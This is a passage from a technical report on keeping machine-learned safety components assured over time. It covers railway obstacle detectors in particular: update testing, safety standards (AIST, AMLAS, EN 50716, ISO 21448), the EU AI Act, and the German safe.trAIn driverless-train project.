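A regression test checks whether an update has introduced new errors, and the cases it uses are called a regression set. For the obstacle detector, the set would contain the original test scenes and every real incident since. If an update introduces errors in 0.3% of scenes, a set of 1,000 independent scenes has a 95% chance of including at least one affected scene. The set gradually becomes less useful because developers who see the same failures every year start to choose models that happen to pass. This is a good reason for AIST's requirement to refresh test data at level 3.

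In shadow running, the new version receives the same live images as the old one, but only the old one can apply the brakes. Comparing the two versions needs little labelling. If the only possible outputs are "obstacle" and "clear", exactly one version is right whenever they disagree. In the example above, they disagree on 8,000 images in a million. Staff who label only those images can count both the 5,000 corrections and the 3,000 new errors, but they will miss the 5,000 images that both versions get wrong.

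Three months of shadow running on 100 trains would include only about 12 people on the track, so this method predicts false stops well but is poor at measuring how often the new version misses people. It also can't show what would have happened with the new version in control, because if that version had braked a second earlier, every later image would have been different.

The railway might then install the update on five trains before the rest. If the railway accepts one false stop per train each month, the five trains should have about five in the first month, and 15 would be a clear warning. Five trains would encounter only two or three people on the track a year, so evidence about people the system misses still has to come from staged tests. Until the other trains are updated, drivers will also have to work with trains that react differently.

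The railway has to keep the old model, together with the programs and settings it ran on, so that it can return to that version if something goes wrong. But the old version may no longer be adequate. If the railway retrained the detector because it had replaced the cameras, going back restores a model that has never been used with the new ones. In that case, the safe fallback is to have a driver take over or to run the train at a lower speed.

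Repeating the full approval for every update would be slow, and operators might put off improvements to avoid it. One answer is a change plan that the developer, operator and assessor agree on before the system enters service. For the obstacle detector, it might look like this:

| Change | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Retraining with new images from the same line and cameras | Regression set, staged track runs, shadow running, release on five trains |
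| New camera or on-board computer | The same, plus a comparison of old and new equipment on the same scenes |
| New line, higher speed or removal of the driver | A new hazard analysis and full approval |

A plan like this is useful only if its limits are specific. "Routine retraining" could describe a small correction or a completely different model, so the plan should specify the model's structure, the sources of the data and the lowest acceptable result in each condition. EU law has a related idea, "substantial modification", which the next section explains.

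### Ageing libraries and computers

A model depends on conventional software, such as the programs that prepare images, run calculations and pass on the result. Much of this software is open-source libraries, which rarely come with a guarantee. AIST holds the companies that use these libraries responsible for finding errors in them. At level 1, a company selects software with a good record and watches for newly discovered defects. At level 2, it also runs its own tests and arranges maintenance for the system's whole service life. At level 3, it confirms that the software meets SIL 1, or a higher SIL if the system needs it.

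A library update can make a model perform worse even when it fixes a bug. If a bug has always shifted each image by one pixel, a model trained with that library has learned from shifted images and may perform worse on correctly aligned ones. For this reason, AIST asks developers to recheck the system after any component changes.

Security makes the choice harder. If someone discovers a weakness in an old library, the operator can install the new version and perhaps retrain, or keep the old one and block attackers by other means, such as disconnecting the computer from outside networks. AIST recommends neither option in general, but expects a record of the reasons for the choice. Public databases of security weaknesses help operators identify libraries that need attention, but they omit bugs that affect only accuracy, which may matter more for a detector on an isolated computer.

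On-board computers go out of production long before the trains that use them are retired. A replacement processor may round numbers differently or need a compressed version of the model, and either can change some outputs. The railway can run the same recorded images through the old and new computers and examine every difference, much as in shadow running. This requires a working old computer, so the railway should buy spares early.

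### Models and data that disappear

An operator that uses an outside company's foundation model over the internet may lose access to it altogether. The company can also withdraw the version the operator tested and offer a newer one that behaves differently. For an inspection tool that writes reports on insulators, this is an update the operator didn't ask for and can't postpone. An annex to AIST's fourth edition advises product developers to choose a supplier, whether or not its model is free, that provides the information they need for quality management, such as the nature of the training data. For equipment with a 20-year life, the buyer should also ask for a fixed copy to run on its own computers, or at least enough notice to test a replacement.

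AIST says developers should ideally keep all their training data so that they can check whether an update has made the model fail on cases it once handled correctly, but privacy rules or a contract may forbid this. AIST warns that the whole argument for a system's quality may fail if it relies on data that turn out to be unavailable in operation. If a railway has to delete footage of identifiable people after a month, for example, it can't build a regression set from real encounters. It could use staged scenes with dummies and consenting staff instead, and it should establish this before designing its update procedure.

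Storage limits how many images a railway can keep, even where the law does not. At half a megabyte per image, one train's 648,000 daily images take up 324 gigabytes, and 100 trains would fill nearly 12 million gigabytes a year. Keeping only the images in which the detector reported something would discard those of people it missed, which are the most valuable. The railway should also keep a random sample and any images taken around the time of a driver's emergency braking or a lidar detection.

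### Who pays for upkeep

A buyer of conventional software can often pay once and then cover occasional corrections. A learned component needs people to monitor it, label new data, retrain it and repeat the tests. The tests may cost more than the training. Supporting a miss rate below 1% takes 299 staged runs. If the railway can fit 20 runs into a night when the line is closed, the tests take 15 nights, and an annual update could require them every year.

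島田 wrote that supplier and customer should agree beforehand on the terms for retraining, among other things, and gave the example of a factory inspection system whose accuracy falls after the customer changes its product. It seems fair for the customer to pay in that case, because the customer caused the change. If a detector fails in its first winter, the supplier has a weaker claim to extra money, because winter was foreseeable. Many cases fall between these two, such as a gradual change in the surroundings that neither company controls.

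How a supplier is paid affects how carefully it looks for drift. Suppliers who charge for each retraining profit from finding drift, but under a fixed annual fee they save money by not finding it. The contract can reduce both incentives by specifying the measurement that triggers retraining and having the operator or a third company take it.

The buyer also has to plan for the supplier's departure, because a finished model is of little use to a successor who can't retrain it. The contract should entitle the railway or plant to the training data, labels, training programs, regression set and a list of the exact library versions. Every few years, someone should check that another team can rebuild the model from these materials.

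## What conformity with a guideline proves, and who checks it

By the time an obstacle detector enters service, its developers have a large file of situation lists, image counts, test results and update plans. An assessor can check that the file contains everything AIST asks for at the component's level. If it does, the detector conforms to the guideline, but it may still miss more people than the railway can accept. Conformity is evidence of safety only if the work recorded in the file leads to a safe component.

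### From internal quality to safety

AIST judges a component by its internal qualities because it assumes that no single number can measure external quality. The approach also assumes that a component is good enough for a given level if its internal qualities meet that level's requirements.

The claim about numbers is true of safety as a whole but not of every part of it, since 299 staged runs can support a limit on how often the detector misses people. The weak point is inferring a level from internal qualities. There is no way to calculate a miss rate from how well the data covers the conditions, and two teams could do the same work and end up with detectors of very different quality.

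Evidence suggests that even one team could. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used to start the training. The models in each set scored nearly the same on ordinary test images. In one experiment, on photographs of the eye, their accuracy varied much more when the images came from a type of camera absent from the training data. A record of how developers collected the data and trained the model would be identical for the best and the worst of these models.

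AIST's list covers tests of the finished model as well as process, and a test on images from another camera would have exposed the difference. Conformity is therefore stronger evidence for situations in which the developers tested the model directly than for those that appear only in the analysis and the data records.

The guideline and IEC 61508 both rely on process, but that doesn't justify equal confidence in the two. Developers of conventional software can trace a fault to a line of code and see which review should have caught it, so the industry has learned from failures in service which activities work. When an AI detector misses a person, it is often unclear whether more images, a different model or another test would have helped.

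The record of experience is also much shorter. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a development method that has succeeded on only two projects has a 1 in 4 chance of failing on the next.

### Arguing the case for one system

An assurance case is the main alternative to a common list of activities. Developers state a claim about one system in one setting, divide it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each. They often draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, the reasoning that links them, evidence and assumptions.

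For the obstacle detector, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What the developers still have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Missing one person in 100 is acceptable | Hazard analysis | Why they expect only one encounter every two years |
| The detector meets this limit | 299 staged runs without a miss | Why it should react to a person as it does to a dummy |
| It will continue to meet the limit | Monthly staged runs and comparison with the lidar | How soon staff would notice a decline |

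A team following a checklist could record the 299 runs without saying why they are relevant. The right-hand column requires the team to explain their relevance, which gives an assessor something specific to dispute. However, every system then needs its own argument, which takes skill to write and review. UL 4600, a standard for automated vehicles, is built around this kind of argument.

### The AMLAS method

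*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), published by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York in 2021, sets out a method for building an assurance case for a learned component. The method has six stages, each with a list of activities, the documents they produce and a template for that part of the argument.

1. **Scoping.** Developers collect the safety requirements that the hazard analysis has assigned to the component, and describe its role and operational domain. AMLAS takes the hazard analysis itself as given.
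2. **Safety requirements.** They turn these into requirements a model can be tested against. Some concern performance, such as a miss rate, and others robustness, such as working in all the expected light.
3. **Data.** They specify what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collect three separate sets: one for development, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification.
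4. **Model learning.** They choose and train a model, test it, and keep a log of the reasons for their choices.
5. **Verification.** They test the model on the verification data, which the people who trained it must not have seen, and may add formal proofs.
6. **Deployment.** They install the model in the wider system, test it in realistic scenarios, and show how the system will detect and tolerate its errors.

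If the work fails at any stage, the team returns to an earlier one. Much of the work overlaps with AIST's, and a railway could use its AIST records as evidence in an AMLAS case. The biggest difference is that AMLAS has no levels. AIST specifies which activities developers of an AISL 1 component should carry out, while developers using AMLAS have to persuade someone that they have done enough.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

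Companies rarely publish their assurance cases, but *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one in full view. It applies all six stages to SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes a car for pedestrians and exists only in a simulator. A radar detects objects on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and another model rejects images unlike the training data.

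The team limited the operational domain to a straight, flat country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. All the images came from the simulator, which labelled them automatically. The pedestrians differed in appearance and movement, and the team separately examined groups such as children and people running.

The main requirements on pedestrian recognition were:

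| Property | Limit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 metres | At least 93% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss, within 80 metres | At most 1% |
| Error in position within 80 metres | At most 50 cm |

The limit on sequences is the strictest limit on misses. If a model missed the pedestrian in 7% of images, and the misses were independent, it would miss two or more images in 4.2% of sequences. To lower that to 1%, it would have to miss no more than about 3.3% of images.

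SMIRK's limits on false detections and misses make sense only in the context of the rest of the system. On the suburban train, the same limit on false detections would allow 648 of them a day, which would be disastrous. SMIRK can tolerate this rate because its network's detections have an effect only when the radar has already found something in the car's path. The limit on misses is also looser than the train's 1%, but SMIRK assists a driver who is still responsible for braking.

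The team concluded that the component was safe enough within its domain, and released the software and the safety case for others to examine. This shows that developers can complete every stage of AMLAS and produce an argument outsiders can follow. It is much weaker evidence that the component would be safe on real roads, because the training and test images share any errors in the simulator, and nobody had to approve SMIRK for use in traffic. The team also adapted the performance limits from an earlier study of pedestrian crossings rather than deriving them from an accident rate that society would accept. A railway would have to derive its own limits from such a rate.

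### Confirmation bias

Developers who write an assurance case are trying to show that their system is safe. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argues that this encourages people to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She wants them to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe.

The best-known example is a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Its operators had commissioned a safety case a few years earlier. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger that caused the fire. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, and treated the case as paperwork to confirm it.

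A supplier whose detector has run for three years without an accident could easily make the same assumption. One protection is to record every objection next to the claim it challenges and keep it there until someone answers it with evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) includes such objections and calls them defeaters. A railway could also pay a second team to argue that the detector is unsafe.

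Checklists are also subject to this bias, since a developer who wants to finish can easily tick "sufficient data". But a missing item on a list is easy to see, whereas a reader who doesn't know the subject may miss a gap in a confident argument.

### Who does the checking

The developer always checks conformity first, and has both the best access to the data and the strongest reason to approve the result. Under a voluntary guideline, nobody else has to check unless the contract requires it.

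A customer can write a conformity check into the contract. *Safety quality management methods in the development of AI modules* (2024) presents assessment sheets based on AIST's guideline. A supplier and customer can use the sheets to agree on the terms of an order and later to share information about the quality achieved. The sheets help most when the customer has someone who can judge the entries.

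A customer who has no such person can bring in an independent assessor. IEC 61508 calls for more independence as the SIL rises, from a separate person at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4. For a learned component, the assessor should do more than read records, for example by relabelling a random sample of images. Finding no errors in 299 images supports a claim that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, and the check takes under two hours at 20 seconds an image. The assessor should also draw a separate sample from each dangerous case, because a random sample of the whole dataset may include no images of a person lying on the track.

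The state usually checks last, and in many countries it has no rules specifically for learned components. The European Union has such rules, but they treat power grids and trains very differently.

### Transport and power under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical records and run a quality management system, among other things.

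A system can be high-risk because of where it is used. Annex III of the Act lists safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product, such as a lift, if EU product law requires a third party to assess that product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for both groups:

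| Safety component in | Where the requirements come from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply or road traffic management | The AI Act directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Lifts, cableways and pressure equipment | The AI Act, alongside the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | New rules under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Trains, road vehicles and aircraft | The laws for each sector, as the EU revises them | No common date |

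The obstacle detector would probably count as high-risk, since it brakes the train to protect people. But trains are in Section B of the Act's Annex I, so most of the Act doesn't apply to them directly. When the Commission writes detailed railway rules on AI safety components, it has to take the Act's requirements into account. Until it writes those rules, the detector's manufacturer has to meet existing railway law but not the Act's requirements on data or records. A cable car with a similar detector would come under those requirements in 2028. Member states may allow real-world tests of high-risk systems in Section B products if they first set up a framework for such tests.

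The classification of the power plant's anomaly detector depends on the amended definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. A model used only to improve performance or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. As long as a separate system shuts the unit down and staff continue their rounds, the detector is probably outside the definition. If the owner ends the rounds and a missed fault could wreck the turbine, the answer is less clear, because the definition includes danger to property but the exception for efficiency tools refers only to health and safety.

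Providers decide a tool's intended purpose, so they have a reason to call a safety tool a maintenance tool. The test based on failure limits this. The Commission has also drafted classification guidelines, which, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), cover the role of human oversight and complex or interconnected systems.

High-risk AI systems do not always need an outside check. The guide to quality management from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, describes two procedures. Either the provider assesses its own system, or a notified body, an organisation the state has authorised for the task, assesses it. Providers of safety components for electricity supply assess their own systems. For lifts and similar products, the law covering the product determines the procedure.

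The amended Act addresses one weakness in AIST's approach, the lack of a contract between a foundation model's developer and the company that adapts the model. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

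### When an update needs a new assessment

The Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A change qualifies if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements, or if it changes the system's intended purpose.

This makes a change plan useful. Suppose a grid operator uses a high-risk model that trips lines to protect them. If the supplier's original assessment covered yearly retraining and set the tests each new version must pass, an update within those limits should not need a new assessment, but using the model for a different kind of protection would need one. AESIA distinguishes substantial, non-substantial and predefined changes. After every change, it expects evidence that the system is still accurate, robust and secure.

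An operator that makes a substantial modification to an AI system takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. A utility that wants its own staff to retrain a model should first find out whether the retraining would count as a substantial modification.

The Act uses different wording for systems already on the market. If a supplier sells the first unit of a system for electricity supply before 2 December 2027, the European Union lets it keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Act does not define a significant change in design. Retraining can change every parameter of a model but leave its structure the same, so a supplier and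 a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the design has changed.

### EN 18286 and the meaning of quality

A harmonised standard gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with EU law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers the provider's quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the European standards bodies adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and a Commission decision makes it applicable on 14 October 2026.

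From then on, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal duties it covers. Those duties concern how the organisation assigns responsibilities, designs and tests its systems, manages data, monitors the systems after sale, and reports serious incidents. The presumption doesn't extend to the accuracy of a particular model. Other standards for the Act are still to come.

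EN 18286 also uses "quality" in a different sense from AIST. In CEN's October 2025 draft, quality can be understood as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, whereas AIST starts with what users need from the system. The draft's contents list shows less than a page on data management, so a grid operator who wants to know whether the training data include storms will still need something like AIST's requirements.

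### What companies report about use and cost

AIST has tested its guideline mainly on invented products. *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, 2nd revision Annex 2* (2021) applies the first edition to five assumed cases: object recognition for a car, inspection of metal parts, an automated wheelchair, house prices and handwritten postcodes. Some lessons were practical. For example, the researchers narrowed the range of houses the product would cover because the house-price data were biased.

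The car example is less reassuring. The researchers specified ASIL D, the strictest grade in ISO 26262, which applies when an accident could be fatal, the situation is common and the driver can hardly prevent the harm. The last condition describes the hazard, but the researchers treated it as something the system had to achieve and assumed that it was "always accomplished". They also chose average measures of detection performance without calculating how these relate to the danger. The trial shows that engineers can work through the guideline's steps, but it does not show that the resulting detector would deserve its grade.

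FDMA, Japan's fire agency, bases its reliability assessment for industrial plants on the guideline's first edition, and AISI devotes an appendix of its data guidebook to the fourth. This adoption shows that experts find the guideline useful, but it is not evidence about failure rates.

*AIシステムの品質を保証するための開発プロセス整備* (小森, 江原 and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account from a company. It describes how a Toshiba division that makes mail-sorting, logistics and station equipment adopted the company's AI quality process. The company-wide checklist had 265 items because it had to suit every Toshiba business, and the division judged the full process too much work to carry out.

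The division's staff compared the process with their existing work on a system that reads postal addresses. Conventional quality assurance already covered the system around the model, but the written process did not adequately cover the model developers, who belonged to another part of Toshiba. The division kept about 40 items and spread them across its projects' existing reviews for planning, system design and final testing. It dropped many of the others because its staff already did the work routinely or its products did not need it. Everyone involved took a two-hour course.

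Every AI project in the division now uses the process. Since it was introduced, none has had a failure after release, and all have stayed within 15% of their planned effort. Developers told the division that the extra burden was small, although some wanted more advice on how to carry out the checks.

These results suggest that a company can fit AI checks into an existing process without disrupting its projects. They are poor evidence that the checks prevent failures. 小森 and colleagues do not give the number of projects or compare them with earlier ones, and the division had no trouble with AI before it introduced the checks. Even ten projects without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%. The division also rates its products as low in AI-specific safety risk and mostly improves existing models, so a railway should not copy the division's 40 items to check an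 obstacle detector.

Costs are harder to establish. Renda and colleagues (2021), in a study for the European Commission's impact assessment of the AI Act, estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend roughly €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. They made this forecast before the Act took its final form, and it does not include the cost of staged runs on a closed track.

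No published study appears to show that learned components built under AIST's guideline, AMLAS or EN 18286 fail less often than others. Such a study would have to be large. If 20% of projects without a guideline had a serious failure in service and using one halved that figure, researchers would need about 200 projects of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for careful companies being more likely to adopt a guideline.

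## Transport: rules and trials

A supplier who follows AIST's guideline still has to meet the standards of the industry that will use the component. Rail is the hardest case for an obstacle detector, because the rail software standard advises against AI in safety functions. Driverless metros have run for more than ten years, but they run on closed tracks. On an ordinary regional line, people, fallen trees and cars can be on the track, so a person or a detection system has to watch for them.

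### The railway standards

EN 50126 sets out a railway system's life cycle, from the first hazard analysis to decommissioning. EN 50129 describes the safety case for signalling equipment. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, covers software development.

According to *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020), EN 50128 mentioned AI only briefly, as a way to forecast and correct faults and plan maintenance, and only at SIL 0, the lowest level. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that the standard did not recommend AI at higher levels. A model that predicts when a set of points will need repair could therefore qualify, but an obstacle detector that brakes the train would go against the standard's advice.

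EN 50716 has changed this very little. Zeller and Schnitzer explain in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025) that the standard's Annex C describes the challenges of AI only in abstract terms. In *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report on a driverless train project, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß interpret the standard as explicitly recommending against the use of AI.

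EN 50128 required the data that configure a program, such as the layout of a particular station, to be complete, correct and compatible with each other and with the program. It highly recommended formal proof at SIL 3 and 4. A supplier might try to apply these rules to a trained model's parameters, which are also data that configure a program, but engineers would have nothing to check a parameter of 0.37 against. They can check a gradient in conventional configuration data against a survey of the line.

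### The driver as a yardstick

EU Regulation 402/2013 gives railways three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. They can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. No code of practice exists for learned obstacle detectors, so developers have turned to the second method and compare the detectors with human drivers.

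Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, point out that the regulation allows a simplified approach if the new system has similar functions and interfaces to the driver it replaces. But few data on how well drivers detect obstacles have been published, so the paper provides 711 measurements from controlled experiments with different speeds, obstacle sizes, colour contrasts and train protection systems.

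Even that many measurements give only an imprecise benchmark of driver performance. If drivers missed seven obstacles in 711 attempts, or about 1%, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2%. Dividing the results by speed or contrast leaves too few misses to compare conditions. Drivers who know they are in an experiment may also be more alert than usual.

The similarity rule could also skew the choice of sensors. *RailGoerl24* (2025), which describes a public dataset of people near railway tracks, notes that an ordinary colour camera resembles the human eye more closely than lidar does. A developer who wants the simplified route therefore has a reason to rely on cameras, although a second kind of sensor would catch some of the people that a camera misses.

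### The safe.trAIn project

The German project safe.trAIn looked for a way to argue that a driverless regional train is safe. It ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with government funding, and its partners included Siemens, two Fraunhofer research institutes and three TÜV organisations, which inspect and certify technical products. The partners planned to produce a prototype and a concept for a safety case, not a product ready for approval.

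The prototype had to detect people on the track and large obstacles that could injure passengers in a collision, such as trees, rocks and cars. German rules already require drivers to watch for anything that could endanger the train. Zeller (2025) says in *safe.trAIn*, a keynote on the project, that protecting people on the track is probably necessary for the public to accept driverless trains.

The safety target was to be as good as a driver overall. Safety experts used event trees, which follow the possible outcomes of an incident step by step, to derive a limit of 1% on the probability of failure on demand. A 1993 study by Hinzen had put the probability of a driver's error at the same figure. The project measured the limit this way:

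probability of failure on demand = 1 − recall

recall = obstacles detected ÷ all obstacles present

If a test has 1,000 scenarios with an obstacle and the system detects 990, its recall is 99%, which just meets the target. Recall does not count false detections, so they need a separate limit.

Meller and colleagues equate the target with SIL 2. This is generous, because a 1% miss rate is the upper limit for SIL 2, and a detector that missed 1.1% of obstacles would be in SIL 1.

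The engineers also had to turn the driver's rulebook into measurable requirements. A driver understands "irregularity" from experience, but the prototype's requirements had to specify how far away it must detect an object of a given size, brightness and reflectivity. The engineers divided the area ahead into three zones. The system only monitors an object in the outer zone, prepares to react if it enters the middle zone, and reacts immediately if it enters the zone around the train's path. The railway operator decides which kinds of object require a reaction and which the train can ignore.

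### Different routes to the same answer

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, relies on redundant channels whose errors are statistically independent. The safe.trAIn engineers tried to make shared errors less likely by using different kinds of sensor and detector. Their prototype used lidar, cameras, satellite positioning and a digital map, with both learned and conventional detectors.

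A fusion program combined the sensors' results into one model of the surroundings and updated it with each new measurement. To balance missed obstacles against false alarms, it required several sensors to agree for some decisions and accepted a single sensor's result for others. Monitors checked the combined list of objects for contradictions and sudden jumps. This design makes it more plausible that the channels' errors are independent, but a railway would still have to test the channels together.

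### The safety argument

The safety case follows the structure of EN 50129, with additions for AI. The project listed 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels, problems with synthetic data, and unreliable behaviour in unusual situations. Developers break each concern down for their own system, write verifiable requirements, and collect evidence that the system meets them. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) demonstrates this on the component that finds the track in a camera image.

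Siemens checked labels manually and automatically, and studied how label errors affected the model. Setting a threshold for label accuracy is harder, because a team may have no way to work out how many more people the train would miss if 97% of labels were correct instead of 99%. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge this problem and leave the decision to a group of railway, safety and AI experts.

The project bases its overall case on five kinds of work: a suitable development process, analysis of the redundant channels, an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, testing, and monitoring in service. Strength in one is supposed to make up for weakness in another. That is sensible, but no calculation shows how much monitoring makes up for a missing test.

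To understand the model, the researchers measured how strongly the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail" influenced its "obstacle" category. The two scores were identical, which Zeller interprets as a sign that the model relied on something the scenes had in common. If that was the rails, the model might react less reliably to a person whose body hides the rails.

### What the assessors found

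The TÜV organisations judged the approach plausible and traceable, with the reservation that the system was only a prototype. However, Röhrig and Walter (2025), who worked on the project for TÜV Rheinland, concluded in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* that the prototype detected obstacles too poorly in tests to be used as intended. Their summary does not give a miss rate. They also found that tests could represent such a complex system only to a limited extent.

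These findings don't contradict each other. A good method for judging a detector should be able to reject one, and safe.trAIn's method did. The project was less successful at showing what would justify acceptance:

| What an assessor needs | Where safe.trAIn left it |
|---|---|
| A safety target based on risk | 1% probability of failure on demand |
| A precise operational domain | A detailed classification of railway conditions |
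| Evidence that the system meets the target | Insufficient detection in tests |
| Tests that represent the line | Dummies at a site in Berlin, and synthetic images without sufficient proof of realism |
| Trustworthy test tools | Some tools inadequately qualified |
| Warning of unfamiliar objects and drift | A prototype for unfamiliar objects, but no drift monitor applied |
| A way to reassess updates | An automated process that repeats the tests and updates the affected evidence |

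Zeller and Schnitzer list four concerns that the project could not show to be under control: synthetic data, unusual situations, the model's uncertainty and data drift. They excluded concept drift as irrelevant, reasoning that people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. However, concept drift could still occur because the operator chooses which objects require a reaction and may change the list, as in the earlier example of loose tarpaulins.

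### Rail since the project ended

Röhrig and Walter think EN 50126 and EN 50129 can be used for AI if standards bodies add sections on AI's particular uncertainties. So far, safe.trAIn has led to two German specifications. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines terms for AI in railways, and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 explains how to describe an operational domain. Neither sets an acceptable miss rate for approval. A European rail research programme has also accepted safe.trAIn's high-level design as a reference architecture.

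A later German project, AutomatedTrain, had the easier task of moving trains without passengers. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the national rail digitalisation programme, it set out to demonstrate driverless shunting and trips to and from sidings with two prototype trains. A Siemens Mobility executive quoted in Global Railway Review said the project shows that fully automated driving on open railways is feasible, but the article still describes approval as a future step.

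Japan has made progress with automated trains by keeping a person in the front cab. Since March 2024, JR Kyushu has run trains on the Kashii Line with an attendant who does not need a driver's licence. The train drives itself between stations, and the attendant makes the emergency stop if something is on the track. This saves on driver training without requiring anyone to prove that a learned model can detect a person on the track.

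### Road: hazards without a fault

For cars, ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed, a field engineers call the safety of the intended functionality. For example, a working camera may miss a pedestrian when dazzled by the evening sun.

Developers using ISO 21448 look for the conditions that trigger such failures and sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They can deal with known hazards by improving the system or restricting where it operates. They have to keep exploring scenarios on roads and in simulation to find unknown hazards.

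JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025) describes how a German reliability consultancy applied statistics to the risk from scenarios nobody has found yet. One of the models JHP used in its work, Crow-AMSAA, describes how the number of discoveries N grows with distance t:

N = λt^β

current rate of discovery = β × N ÷ t

Suppose test drivers find 20 kinds of hazardous scenario in the first 10,000 km and a total of 40 by 40,000 km. The distance has quadrupled while the total has doubled, so β is 0.5. The current rate is 0.5 × 40 ÷ 40,000, or one new kind every 2,000 km, which is far too often to stop testing. A low rate would be more encouraging, but only for the roads and weather covered by the tests, and it would not show how serious the next discovery will be.

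JHP also compared three versions of a lidar detector trained on datasets of increasing size. Between the second and third versions, precision (the share of detections that were real objects) hardly improved, but recall (the share of real objects that were detected) still rose considerably. A supplier who stopped training once precision levelled off would have kept a detector that missed more objects than the third version did.

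ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles more directly. Zeller and Schnitzer summarise its process as choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and testing. Each stage supplies evidence for an assurance case. But the document doesn't specify the safety requirements the AI must meet, so two carmakers could follow the same process and end up with very different miss rates.

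UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies the assurance-case approach to a whole vehicle that drives without human supervision. It has long lists of topics that developers must either address or justify leaving out. It also calls for independent assessment and for in-service measurements that show whether each claim still holds. It sets no minimum test distance or maximum accident rate.

### Air and sea

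Aviation goes further than road or rail in stating how critical a learned component may be. Conventional aircraft software is assigned a level from A to E according to the harm a failure could cause. Level A software must meet a strict code coverage standard (MC/DC), but testers learn nothing useful about a neural network from this measure. In its 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes "learning assurance" instead. Developers set requirements for the data and the model, train and verify the model, then verify it again after converting it for the aircraft's computer.

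The paper covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more independent systems for later. EASA also expects to restrict applications that include AI at level A or B, where a failure could kill people. The remaining levels are C, where a failure might injure passengers or greatly increase the crew's workload, and those below it.

In November 2025, EASA began turning this guidance into formal rules with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, open for comment until February 2026. The proposal covers models trained on labelled or unlabelled data. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for models that finish learning before they enter service. It was still a draft at the end of 2025.

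In shipping, the classification society Bureau Veritas issued a guideline on machine learning in 2025. Classification societies check ships against their own rules, and insurers usually expect a ship to be classed. If a society writes a voluntary guideline into those rules, shipowners can find it hard to ignore even where no law requires it.

### How critical a component each regime accepts

| Regime | Conventional evidence that doesn't fit | Substitute | Limit on criticality |
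|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50716 and EN 50129 | Software specification and design | None agreed | AI advised against in safety functions |
| ISO 21448 | Complete specification of behaviour | Scenarios and a search for unknown hazards | None stated |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Software design and code review | Data specification, AI safety analysis and assurance case | None stated |
| UL 4600 | Fixed list of activities | Independently assessed safety case | None stated |
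| EASA's concept paper | Software design and code coverage | Learning assurance | Level C expected |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Software design and code coverage | Assured process for data and training | Not in force as a draft |

"None stated" means that the carmaker has to make the case for each system, and an assessor may still reject a learned component. But a carmaker with a persuasive argument could use a component in a more critical role than an aircraft or railway assessor would allow.

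### A test against a real accident

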